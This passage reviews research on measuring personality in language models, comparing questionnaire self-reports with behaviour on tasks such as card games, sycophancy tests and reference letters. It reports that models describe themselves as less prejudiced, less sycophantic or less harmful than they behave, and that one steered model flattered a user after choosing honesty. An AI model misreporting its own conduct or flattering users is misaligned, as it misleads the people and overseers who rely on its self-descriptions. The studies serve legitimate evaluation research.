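### Building the factors from models' own answers

Another approach is to repeat the dictionary research with models and see which dimensions appear. *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* did this with interview-like conversations (N = 400) and exploratory factor analysis, and found five factors unlike the human ones. Items written specially for models have also produced five factors that don't match the Big Five.

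The match in the number of factors is probably a coincidence, because the number depends on the items and on the rule for deciding when to stop extracting factors. The difference in the factors' content matters more, because it suggests that the Big Five may be the wrong dimensions for models even if models differ in lasting ways.

### From "no invariance" to "no trait"

Sühr and colleagues conclude that models may lack personality in the human sense, or that the questionnaires may measure something else in models. In either case, they argue, applying the human tests to current models is futile. This seems right as a warning against interpreting the scores for the models and settings they tested. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the models have no traits.

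The Tsimane results show why the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. The BFI failed among the Tsimane, but few people would infer that all Tsimane adults are equally sociable or hard-working. Everybody who knows them can see that they are individuals with lasting habits. For models, the questionnaire was supposed to help establish this, so its failure leaves the question open, and other evidence is needed to settle it.

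Factor analysis can also miss a real tendency because it detects only differences between responses. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every sadistic cruelty item in all 401 runs, which made factor analysis impossible. A respondent with a firm aversion to cruelty would be expected to answer this consistently, but so would a model trained to give that answer to any such question. Only the model's behaviour outside the questionnaire could distinguish the two.

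Invariance can be partial. If 10 of a scale's 12 items work the same way in two groups, researchers can let the other two differ and still compare the groups. Some researchers reject strict invariance as a requirement altogether. *GYROval* (2026), which tests models' cultural values, notes that the human index it uses does not show invariance across countries, and that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, does not accept the requirement. But an index with different loadings in each group needs some other justification, such as predicting the same outcomes in all of them, and researchers can't assume that it does so in models.

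Inferring a real trait from good factor structure is no safer than the opposite inference. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports that simulated men and women passed the test of equal loadings, with the CFI falling only from .954 to .953. It fell to .932 when the researchers also made the intercepts equal, so support for comparing average scores was limited. The simulated respondents' orderly answers could come from the kind of knowledge about people that Liu and colleagues found in models.

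What a factor analysis can show therefore depends on who the respondents are:

| Respondents | Source of the differences | What five clear factors would show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | Random sampling and temperature | The model's answers vary together by trait from run to run |
| Personas on one model | The persona prompts | The model knows how traits go together in people |
| Different models | Training and design | The Big Five describe how models differ |

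Only a sample of different models can show whether the Big Five describe how models differ. A good test would need many models from separate developers, balanced items that make sense for a model, and separate analyses of base and tuned versions. It would also need a human sample of the same size, because 50 people answering a 60-item questionnaire might not produce five clear factors either. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop using human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. The results so far support that advice for comparing models, but they give less reason to abandon the questionnaires in studies of how well models imitate people, where the aim is to reproduce the human structure.

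## Whether a model's answers predict its behaviour

A developer who chooses a model for its high conscientiousness score presumably wants careful work from it. The score helps only if models that describe themselves as careful also work carefully, which researchers have tested in several ways.

### The BFI against five measures of behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (the ability to control impulses and stick to goals) to 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. In separate conversations, the models did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, which gave five measures of behaviour. The last two columns show what Han and colleagues expected, based on research on people.

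| Measure | What the model did | Traits that should raise it | Traits that should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Stereotyping | Assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness |
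| Overconfidence | Answered factual questions and rated its confidence | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Inconsistent confidence | Rated its confidence in the same answers again | Neuroticism | The other four |
| Sycophancy | Judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after a user took the opposite side | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | Openness |

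Han and colleagues gave each model the questionnaires and behavioural tasks 27 times, using three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats. They then tested whether each model's trait scores were associated with its behaviour across these runs. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from people, where chance would give 50%. Chance alone should make only about 5% of associations significant, so some of them may be real, but they don't consistently match the associations found in people.

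Larger models did somewhat better. Among all associations, including those that were not significant, 82% were in the right direction in Qwen3 235B, 68% in GPT-4o and 64% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Qwen's figure was clearly above 50%. If all 12 models were at chance, the probability that at least one would do as well as Qwen would still be about one in four.

Some of the tasks are also doubtful measures of character. The card game's prompt gives the number and value of the good and bad cards and tells the model to maximise its points. A model that works out the best number of cards will choose that number whether it is bold or timid.

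Han and colleagues then used persona prompts to make the models more agreeable, and tested whether a run's agreeableness and sycophancy scores predicted whether it had used the persona. With one version of the prompt, a run that scored one standard deviation higher on self-reported agreeableness had about 50 times the odds of having used the persona, while a run that scored one standard deviation higher on sycophancy had odds only 3% higher. Another version had a significant but small effect on sycophancy. A persona meant to raise self-regulation likewise changed the self-reports but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

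### Broad traits and single acts

Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, with correlations of about .20. With 27 runs, a true correlation of that size would be significant only about one time in six, so a count of significant results is weak evidence against the BFI.

The directions of the associations are harder to explain by the small sample alone. If the true correlation were .20, about 84% of samples of 27 would show a positive correlation. In Han and colleagues' data, the share of associations in the expected direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness.

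A better defence is that Han and colleagues looked for associations within each model, so they compared runs that differed only in settings and random sampling. The human correlation of .20 instead describes differences between people. A model could be more sycophantic than other models, and its questionnaire answers could reflect this, even if neither its answers nor its sycophancy varied much from run to run.

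Researchers can meet the original objection by narrowing the questions or broadening the behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by many of the same researchers, narrows the questions. It tests 11 models on four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Its questions are based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform that particular act. For example, they ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, while the BFI asks about being cautious in general. In people, intentions measured this way correlate about .47 with behaviour.

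When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated .40 on average with behaviour on three of the tasks. Big Five scores did far worse under the same conditions. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, and one of those was in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about four significant results.

The first two columns of the next table give the correlation between answers and behaviour, using the set of questions that predicted best on each task. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two settings.

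| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour across the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The correlation is negative for implicit bias. A model sorted words in a more stereotyped way in runs where it stated a stronger intention to sort them without bias. The researchers count this as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a prejudice sometimes show the same reversal. That seems generous, since anyone who took the stated intention at face value would expect the opposite result.

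### Why a shared conversation helps

The sycophancy result disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The models described themselves in much the same way in both settings (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour changed. In Qwen 235B, sycophancy in one setting correlated at −.96 with sycophancy in the other, almost a complete reversal.

The likely explanation is priming. Each set of questions describes a policy, such as playing to avoid losses, and asks how far the model intends to follow it. In a shared conversation, the policy and the model's answers are still in its context when the task begins, so the questionnaire partly causes the behaviour it seems to predict.

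The correlations for honesty and implicit bias held across conversations, so priming can't account for them. The researchers suggest that training shapes both the answers and the behaviour in both cases, which is plausible for implicit bias, where behaviour was nearly identical in the two settings. But only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation over the tasks as a whole. Qwen 235B's fell from .72 to −.14.

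For most practical purposes, the separate conversations are the relevant test, because people don't give a chatbot a questionnaire about its intentions before asking it for advice. Giving the models thirty different personas made their self-reports more stable between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but the correlation between answers and behaviour rose only to .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty.

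### Averaging behaviour over real work

The second approach, Epstein's, is to average behaviour over many occasions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents on tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue. They kept only behavioural features on which models were consistent within a task, fairly consistent across tasks, and different from one another. Factor analysis reduced these features to six dimensions, four of which seemed to match a BFI trait.

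The models' BFI scores were nearly unrelated to the behavioural dimensions. Conscientiousness correlated .12 with how regularly a model stated a plan, and extraversion correlated .07 with an "energetic" style. Agreeableness correlated −.20 with a dimension called "responsible", the opposite of the expected direction. None of these three correlations was significant. The average correlation over all 30 pairs of trait and dimension was .11, ignoring minus signs. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models had both kinds of score, and chance alone would then give an average of about .10.

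This is stronger evidence against the BFI than the card game is, because it concerns differences between models and averages behaviour over many tasks. But with 65 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .07 runs from about −.18 to .31, so a link as strong as the usual human one could still exist for that pair. The behaviours also match the questionnaire traits only loosely. "Responsible" mostly reflects words such as "we", "you" and "please", and "energetic" reflects phrases such as "let me check", but an agent can be thoroughly cooperative without writing "please".

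### Questions written for models

The problem may be the questionnaires' human vocabulary. If words like "sociable" and "anxious" don't describe how models differ, even a model that could describe itself accurately would have no way to do so on the BFI. Contreras designed his 300 items to test this. He also collected samples of the models' behaviour to compare with their answers to the 240 statements and the scenarios already described. Each of the 25 models answered 20 everyday requests five times, which gave 2,500 samples.

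The statements formed five scales: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal of ambiguous requests), boldness (original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers). The scales' alphas were between .93 and .97. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the samples on the same five tendencies, and three language models rated all of them. No model rated output from its own developer's models.

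| Tendency | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and model judges | Human raters and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so their ratings reflected real differences between models, but the models' self-reports barely predicted those differences. Guardedness is the clearest example, because human raters were most consistent about it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

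Unreliable human ratings explain only a little of why the correlations are low. Their reliability ranged from .31 to .62, which caps the correlations at about .55 to .78. After correction for unreliability in both measures, four of the five correlations are still between −.18 and .26.

Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation of .40, about 71% of the highest value the ratings allowed. One might expect this, since verbosity is easy to observe and not very shameful to admit. Yet self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote, whereas the human ratings correlated .44. The scale may reflect padding, such as offers of further help, more than length.

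Even this exception is uncertain, because with 25 models the confidence interval for .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of this size. The verbosity scale also changed considerably when he left out OpenAI's four models. The average over all five scales is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18, which rules out a moderate relationship overall.

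For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings and only .18 with those of people who rated the same kind of output. The difference was just significant (p = .04), in a single test that Contreras did not correct for the other comparisons. Researchers often let one language model judge another because human ratings are expensive. If the difference holds up, a questionnaire checked this way could appear valid because the self-reports and the model judges' ratings reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant is like.

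So human trait words are not the whole problem. The requests may still have been too ordinary to bring out some tendencies, and Contreras points out that a questionnaire might elicit a way of answering that doesn't appear in normal chat. Neither possibility would make the scores better at predicting behaviour in normal chat.

### Sexism, racism and morality in realistic tasks

Researchers also use questionnaires to look for prejudice in models, where a misleading score could do real harm. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared three such questionnaires with tasks that people actually give to chatbots:

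| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Writing reference letters for male and female candidates | Difference in stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a US city | Difference in the areas' social and economic conditions |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advising on everyday dilemmas | Whether the advice upholds the value in question |

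The questionnaires passed a test of convergent validity. Across 17 models, sexism scores correlated .47 with racism scores, and endorsing authority correlated .43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Both links also appear in people. (With 17 models, a rank correlation must reach about .49 to be significant, so this is modest support.)

The scores did not predict behaviour. For sexism and racism, they correlated negatively with the tasks, so models that scored lower for prejudice tended to show more of it in their writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women used many words about warmth, such as "warm and generous spirit". For morality, the correlations were weakly positive or negative.

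The researchers suggest that an item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a response learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't look like a question about prejudice. Ability might add to the effect, since the larger models within a family often had lower racism scores but more unequal housing recommendations. A larger model may be better at identifying the acceptable answer to a racism item, and may also have learned more about which neighbourhoods are rich and which are mostly Black.

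One task per questionnaire is weak evidence for a general conclusion. A model could write biased letters and still treat men and women equally when it screens applications. But to be useful, a questionnaire must predict behaviour on at least some tasks of this kind, and here the results were falsely reassuring on two of them.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

A developer might skip the questionnaire and ask a model how often it would do something. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried this with nine evaluations and 12 entries, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some models count as two entries, one with reasoning and one without. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, in each of many academic subjects. The model had to predict its rate for each subject.

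When Blandfort and Pawar gave the models only a description of the situation, the models' predictions of how often they would give in correlated .04 with how often they did. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to .24.

When the models saw the same test questions but predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, their predictions correlated .28 with actual behaviour. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at .35. So a model's description of itself contained little that was specific to that model. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, although they may have been slightly better.

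Asking models about themselves added a bias. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in concrete scenarios and found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, where models often erred in the other direction and described themselves as more impulsive than they were.

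Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can predict in which situations it will misbehave, whereas a personality score is meant to compare it with other models. Their explanation may apply to both: models are trained on a great deal of text about AI assistants, but ordinary training doesn't reward them for keeping track of their own habits. If all models answer a questionnaire based on roughly the same idea of an assistant, the differences between their scores will mostly reflect other things, such as response bias.

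### When a prompt assigns the trait

Trait prompts can still change results on standard tests, sometimes drastically. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) told models including GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick to respond as somebody with a given level of one of the Big Five traits. They built the descriptions from the 104 adjective pairs that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. On the IPIP-NEO, the low, medium and high settings moved the trait scores towards 1, 3 and 5, as intended.

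Prompting for low conscientiousness had by far the largest effect. The prompt, which describes somebody "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and so on, lowered the models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. It also lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. High extraversion lowered truthfulness by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1 and 9.4 in Llama 3, with little effect on general knowledge.

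These tests measure "behaviour" in a somewhat loose sense. Most consist of multiple-choice questions, and a model playing a careless person may choose wrong answers because a careless person would. Choosing the wrong answer to a question about ethics is also different from acting unethically. One of the benchmarks, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help somebody build weapons, so a lower score arguably means the model is safer.

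A prompt that combines several traits gives better evidence of a change in something besides competence. When prompted to have low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, GPT-4.1 lost 26.4 points on a test of everyday moral judgement and less than 3 on general knowledge. The small loss in general knowledge is odd, because prompting for low conscientiousness alone had reduced that score substantially. The effects may depend heavily on the exact wording, and Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one prompt format.

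Choices in a game can also follow the assigned trait. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents chose locations under threat from a simulated predator, and the researchers fitted a number to their choices. Raising the trait level in a Big Five prompt raised this number, with a rank correlation of .88. Prompts about the specific behaviour had slightly higher correlations (.92 to .93), moved the number over a wider range, and had fewer side effects on how the agents learned.

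These results seem to contradict those of Han and colleagues, whose personas hardly affected behaviour. Whether the prompt asked for more or less of a trait may explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues asked for more agreeableness and self-regulation, qualities that assistants are already trained to show. Fitz and colleagues got their largest effects by asking for the opposite. When they asked for high conscientiousness, their best reported results were gains of 3.5 and 6.9 points on one part of the ethics test.

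A model's default score may not predict its default behaviour, even if trait prompts reliably change behaviour. The prompt affects the questionnaire answers and the task behaviour separately, as it did in the study of social media posts. The example below uses invented numbers for three models, first with no persona and then with a prompt that makes them careless.

| Model | Conscientiousness, default | Errors per 100 tasks, default | Conscientiousness, careless prompt | Errors per 100 tasks, careless prompt |
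|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 10 | 1.2 | 36 |
| B | 4.4 | 16 | 1.4 | 42 |
| C | 4.6 | 10 | 1.6 | 36 |

The prompt adds 26 errors in every model, so a company has good reason to stop users from assigning such a persona. Among the default scores, the correlation between conscientiousness and errors is exactly zero, so the questionnaire would not help a developer choose between A, B and C. Pooling all six rows of scores and errors would hide this, because the correlation would then be −.97 and a researcher might call the questionnaire an excellent predictor of careless work.

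## Alternatives to self-report for measuring models

If a model's self-description is a poor guide to its behaviour, researchers can stop asking for one. They have tried four main replacements:

| Method | What researchers observe | Who scores it | Weakness of self-report it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario test | The action a model picks in a described situation | A fixed key | General items that models often refuse to answer |
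| Observer ratings | Conversations with the model | People or other models | The model is the only source of information about itself |
| Behavioural profile | Choices when the model acts, gives advice or does a task | A fixed key | All the answers come from one setting |
| Word judgements | Ratings of many thousands of words | A statistical model | Response bias, and items that presuppose a human life |

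The NEO, BFI and TDA became established because their scores are repeatable, agree with other measures and predict outcomes such as grades. Zierahn and colleagues would require any instrument for models to meet similar standards: retest reliability, consistency across situations and measurement invariance. Alternatives to self-report so far meet such standards only partly.

### From questionnaire item to scenario

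Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built TRAIT, a scenario test with 8,000 questions. They had GPT-4 expand 71 questionnaire items (44 from the BFI and 27 from the Short Dark Triad) into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations at random from a database of common-sense knowledge. GPT-4 kept the five most relevant and wrote a question about each, with four possible actions, two that suit somebody high on the trait and two that suit somebody low on it.

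| Stage | Example for extraversion |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire item | "I'm outgoing and sociable" |
| Specific description | Prefers sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones |
| Scenario | A user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. What should they do? |
| High options | Keep the walks social; invite a new friend to a mindfulness class |
| Low options | Start walking alone; take up a quiet, solitary hobby |

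The model answers each question twice, with the letters of the high and low options swapped the second time. The researchers average each option's probability over the two orders and count the most probable option as the answer. The trait score is the percentage of questions with a "high" answer, so GPT-4's agreeableness score of 86 means that it chose an agreeable action on 86% of the questions.

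In the example, the model is giving advice, and even an outgoing person might recommend solitary walks to someone who wants to clear their mind. Models trained as assistants averaged 33 on extraversion, and base models averaged 47. The gap could reflect a difference in character, but the assistants may simply give more sensible advice.

The next table compares TRAIT's Big Five questions with two questionnaires. The figures are averages over eight models, most of them small.

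| | BFI | IPIP-NEO | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals when answering freely | 53.9% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| Answers that changed with option order | 62.0% | 62.3% | 33.5% |
| Answers that changed across three prompts | 37.2% | 44.5% | 31.6% |
| Answers that changed after paraphrasing | 22.9% | 24.5% | 24.5% |

TRAIT clearly reduces refusals and the effect of option order, but it does no better than the questionnaires when the wording changes. Even a change in 33.5% of answers is a lot, since a model that chose between high and low at random would change half.

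Single scenarios are also weak evidence about a trait. For 52% of the agreeableness descriptions, models split their five answers three to two, a split that five coin tosses would produce 62.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that people adapt to circumstances too. TRAIT compensates by asking 1,000 questions per trait, much as Epstein combined many observations of each person. If the questions are independent, a score near 50 has a standard error of only about 1.6 points.

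There is less evidence for TRAIT's validity. In a sample of 200 questions, two psychology professionals correctly identified which options indicated a high or low level of the trait 97.5% of the time, which supports the test's content validity. When a prompt assigned a high or low trait level, scores moved in the right direction in 77.5% of cases, compared with 45% for the BFI. Like the earlier persona result, this doesn't show that a model's default scores are valid.

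TRAIT scores did not match the same models' questionnaire scores. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a fault in self-report, but the disagreement alone can't show which method is wrong. In Contreras's study, the scenario results also didn't match the models' self-reports. Lee and colleagues did not test whether TRAIT predicts behaviour in open conversation, which they suggest as a subject for later work. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) nevertheless uses TRAIT as a "validated" framework for measuring the dark traits.

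### Ratings by several observers

Psychologists who study chimpanzees rely on ratings from people who know the animals. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, used the same method for personas. They gave GPT-4o 100 characters to play, each with an assigned level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. Fifteen observers, also played by GPT-4o, talked with each character as relatives, friends or colleagues, in five situations each. Every observer then rated the character on 50 IPIP items, and the researchers averaged the fifteen ratings.

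One character, Ethan, had the lowest possible level of agreeableness. He rated himself 1.7 out of 5 on the trait, but observers rated him 3.0 on average. When his mentor asked for advice about dividing up a project's resources, Ethan suggested sticking to the current plan and apologised for not being more help. Across all the characters, observers' agreeableness ratings were 0.91 points higher than self-ratings. GPT-4o seems to convey a character's unpleasantness more fully in self-ratings than in behaviour.

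To compare two sources, Huang and Hadfi rank the characters by each source's scores and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a character's two ranks and n is the number of characters. Ranks don't depend on how generous a rater is. If one observer gives three characters 2, 3 and 4 and another gives the same characters 3, 4 and 5, ρ is 1.

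To measure how well the observers agree with one another, a researcher can correlate every pair of observers and put the mean correlation into the formula for alpha, with observers in place of items. If two observers correlate .50 on average, the reliability of the averaged rating is .83 with five observers, .88 with seven and .94 with fifteen. Huang and Hadfi found that extra observers added little after five to seven. The formula gives the same levelling-off for any raters who agree moderately well, although they liken the number to the size of people's innermost social circle. The formula also counts shared errors as agreement, which matters when every observer is the same model.

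Sixteen people provided an outside check. Each read five conversations and rated the character on the same items.

| | Self-report and assigned level | Observers and assigned level | Self-report and people | Observers and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |
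| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |

The self-reports mostly repeat the prompt. The observers' ratings agree better with people's ratings on three traits, but with 16 ratings a correlation has to reach about .50 to be significant, so the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The distances between scores are more consistent, as people's ratings were closer to the observers' than to the self-reports for all five traits, and with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 as well as GPT-4o. Averaging may explain part of this, because an average of fifteen ratings tends to lie nearer the middle of the scale.

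All of these subjects are characters, so the study doesn't show whether observers could tell one model's default manner from another's. Contreras's human raters and model judges did agree moderately about default behaviour, but their agreement doesn't show whether the ratings predict anything else.

### Choices in four settings

A model can also behave differently when it advises a user than when it does the work itself. *Your LLM, Your Style* (August 2026) tests both with 3,200 forced-choice questions about 20 behaviours. Each behaviour has 40 questions in each of four settings: the model says what it would do, advises on daily life, advises on a task, or carries out a task.

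Three of the behaviours are the BFI-2's facets of conscientiousness. In place of the questionnaire item "Keeps things neat and tidy", one scenario offers a choice between rummaging through thirty jumbled spice jars and arranging them alphabetically. The researchers gave an attractive reason for each option so that neither is obviously better, which should weaken the influence of social desirability.

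Within a setting, a model's profile over the 20 behaviours correlated .93 between two random halves of the questions. Between settings, the correlation averaged .76, and between first-person choices and tasks it was only .63. These are profile correlations, so they are weak evidence that models differ.

A more serious problem is that the riskier or looser option is always A and the more careful or honest one is always B. A model that answered B every time would score 100 on seven behaviours, such as orderliness and fairness, and 0 on the other 13, such as financial risk-taking. Its scores on the two halves of the test would correlate perfectly. The seven models in a later experiment chose A only about 21% of the time by default, which could reflect caution, a bias towards the letter B, or both.

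The 22.7-point gap between these profiles and self-reports is also hard to interpret. A model that marks 4 out of 5 on every tidiness item scores 75 on the rescaled questionnaire. If it chooses the tidy option every time, it scores 100 on its choices, a gap of 25 points even though both results indicate that it is tidy. Correlating the two scores across models would be a better test of convergence.

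The "axes" are directions in a model's internal activity. For each behaviour, the axis is the difference between the model's average activity while it processes reasons for one option and its average activity while it processes reasons for the other. Adding the axis to the model's activity while it writes shifts its choices toward one option, and subtracting it shifts them toward the other. Across seven open models, steering one way raised the share of A answers from 21% to 83%, and steering the other way lowered it to 10%. Axes taken from first-person reasons also worked on tasks, so they aren't tied to one way of asking.

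The axes for individual behaviours are less specific than one would like. In Llama 3.1 8B, a behaviour's own axis moved choices by 78 points on average. The axis of a different behaviour, at almost a right angle to it, moved them by 43, and a random direction by 9. In one case, the axis for sensation seeking made the model leave its recipes scattered, as the axis for disorganisation did, but the model gave the thrill of the search as its reason. A score based only on choices would attribute both results to disorganisation.

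Tasks come closest to a test of real behaviour, but the score depends on the option letter the model states before it starts work, and the work can contradict that choice. One steered model, for example, chose to give a professor honest feedback and then wrote "You're a genius". The researchers have not tested whether the profiles predict behaviour outside their own scenarios.

### A hundred thousand words

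Kriegmair and Wulff, whose ten models rated single words, avoid descriptions of people altogether. They split every rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + consensus + bias + model-specific response + noise

Suppose the overall mean rating is 4.0 and the models' average for "wedding" is 5.5, so the consensus part is +1.5. Model X rates all words 0.3 higher than average, which is its bias. The mean, consensus and bias add up to a predicted rating of 5.8 for "wedding". If model X's long-run average for the word is 6.4, its model-specific response is +0.6, and a single rating of 6 includes noise of −0.4.

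Consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average and model-specific differences for 16.9%, which leaves 51% for bias and noise together. Even if all of that 51% were noise, the average of five ratings would have a reliability of about 16.9 / (16.9 + 51/5) = .62 for the model-specific part of a single word. The repeated ratings used an identical prompt, so this estimate does not account for changes in the prompt's wording.

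The bias term removes a constant tendency to rate towards one end of the scale, but not a tendency to use the extremes. Using the extremes raises the ratings of words that are already rated high and lowers those of words rated low, so it ends up in the model-specific part. The predictions from scale to scale suggest that models also differ in other ways. A model's own responses on the other 13 scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as other models' responses did. If models differed only in how extreme their ratings were, other models' responses should have predicted about as well.

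The models' ratings correlated with people's at .48 to .67, depending on the model. This supports the ratings as judgements of words, but it does not show that they agree with another measure of how models differ. It is also not yet known whether a model that rates "wedding" as unusually exciting behaves differently from other models.

### Position and label bias in tasks

When a model chooses between actions, it has no statement to agree with, so a tendency to agree can't distort the result. But a bias toward one answer letter can still look like a preference for risk, as in the lottery tasks. If B is always the riskier option and a model picks B in 80% of problems regardless of their content, it appears to favor risk 80% of the time. Swapping the letters in half of the problems lowers that figure to 50%, which correctly shows no preference.

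Meyer and colleagues conclude that tasks are, if anything, worse than questionnaires for measuring models. Models' average bias was .51 on the risk measures, which include two choice tasks, and .30 on the personality scales. A model's bias was also more stable within one type of instrument than between self-reports and tasks. Researchers therefore have to balance each task separately instead of measuring the bias on a questionnaire and subtracting it from the task score.

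TRAIT's scoring controls for a model's bias toward particular answer letters by swapping the letters. Observer ratings need a different check, because the observers also answer on a rating scale, and fifteen copies of one model may share the same bias. When Huang and Hadfi reversed the response scale, the gaps between self-reports and observer ratings hardly changed, which suggests that the gaps mostly don't come from the scale's direction.

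Balancing makes a score easier to interpret, but researchers can show that it predicts anything only by comparing it with behaviour measured separately. The records of 80 models at work that Zhao and colleagues analysed would be a natural criterion. Researchers would first need larger samples, because most of these studies have only nine or ten models, and at that size a correlation must exceed about .63 to be significant. A good chance of detecting a correlation of .30 would require about 85 models.
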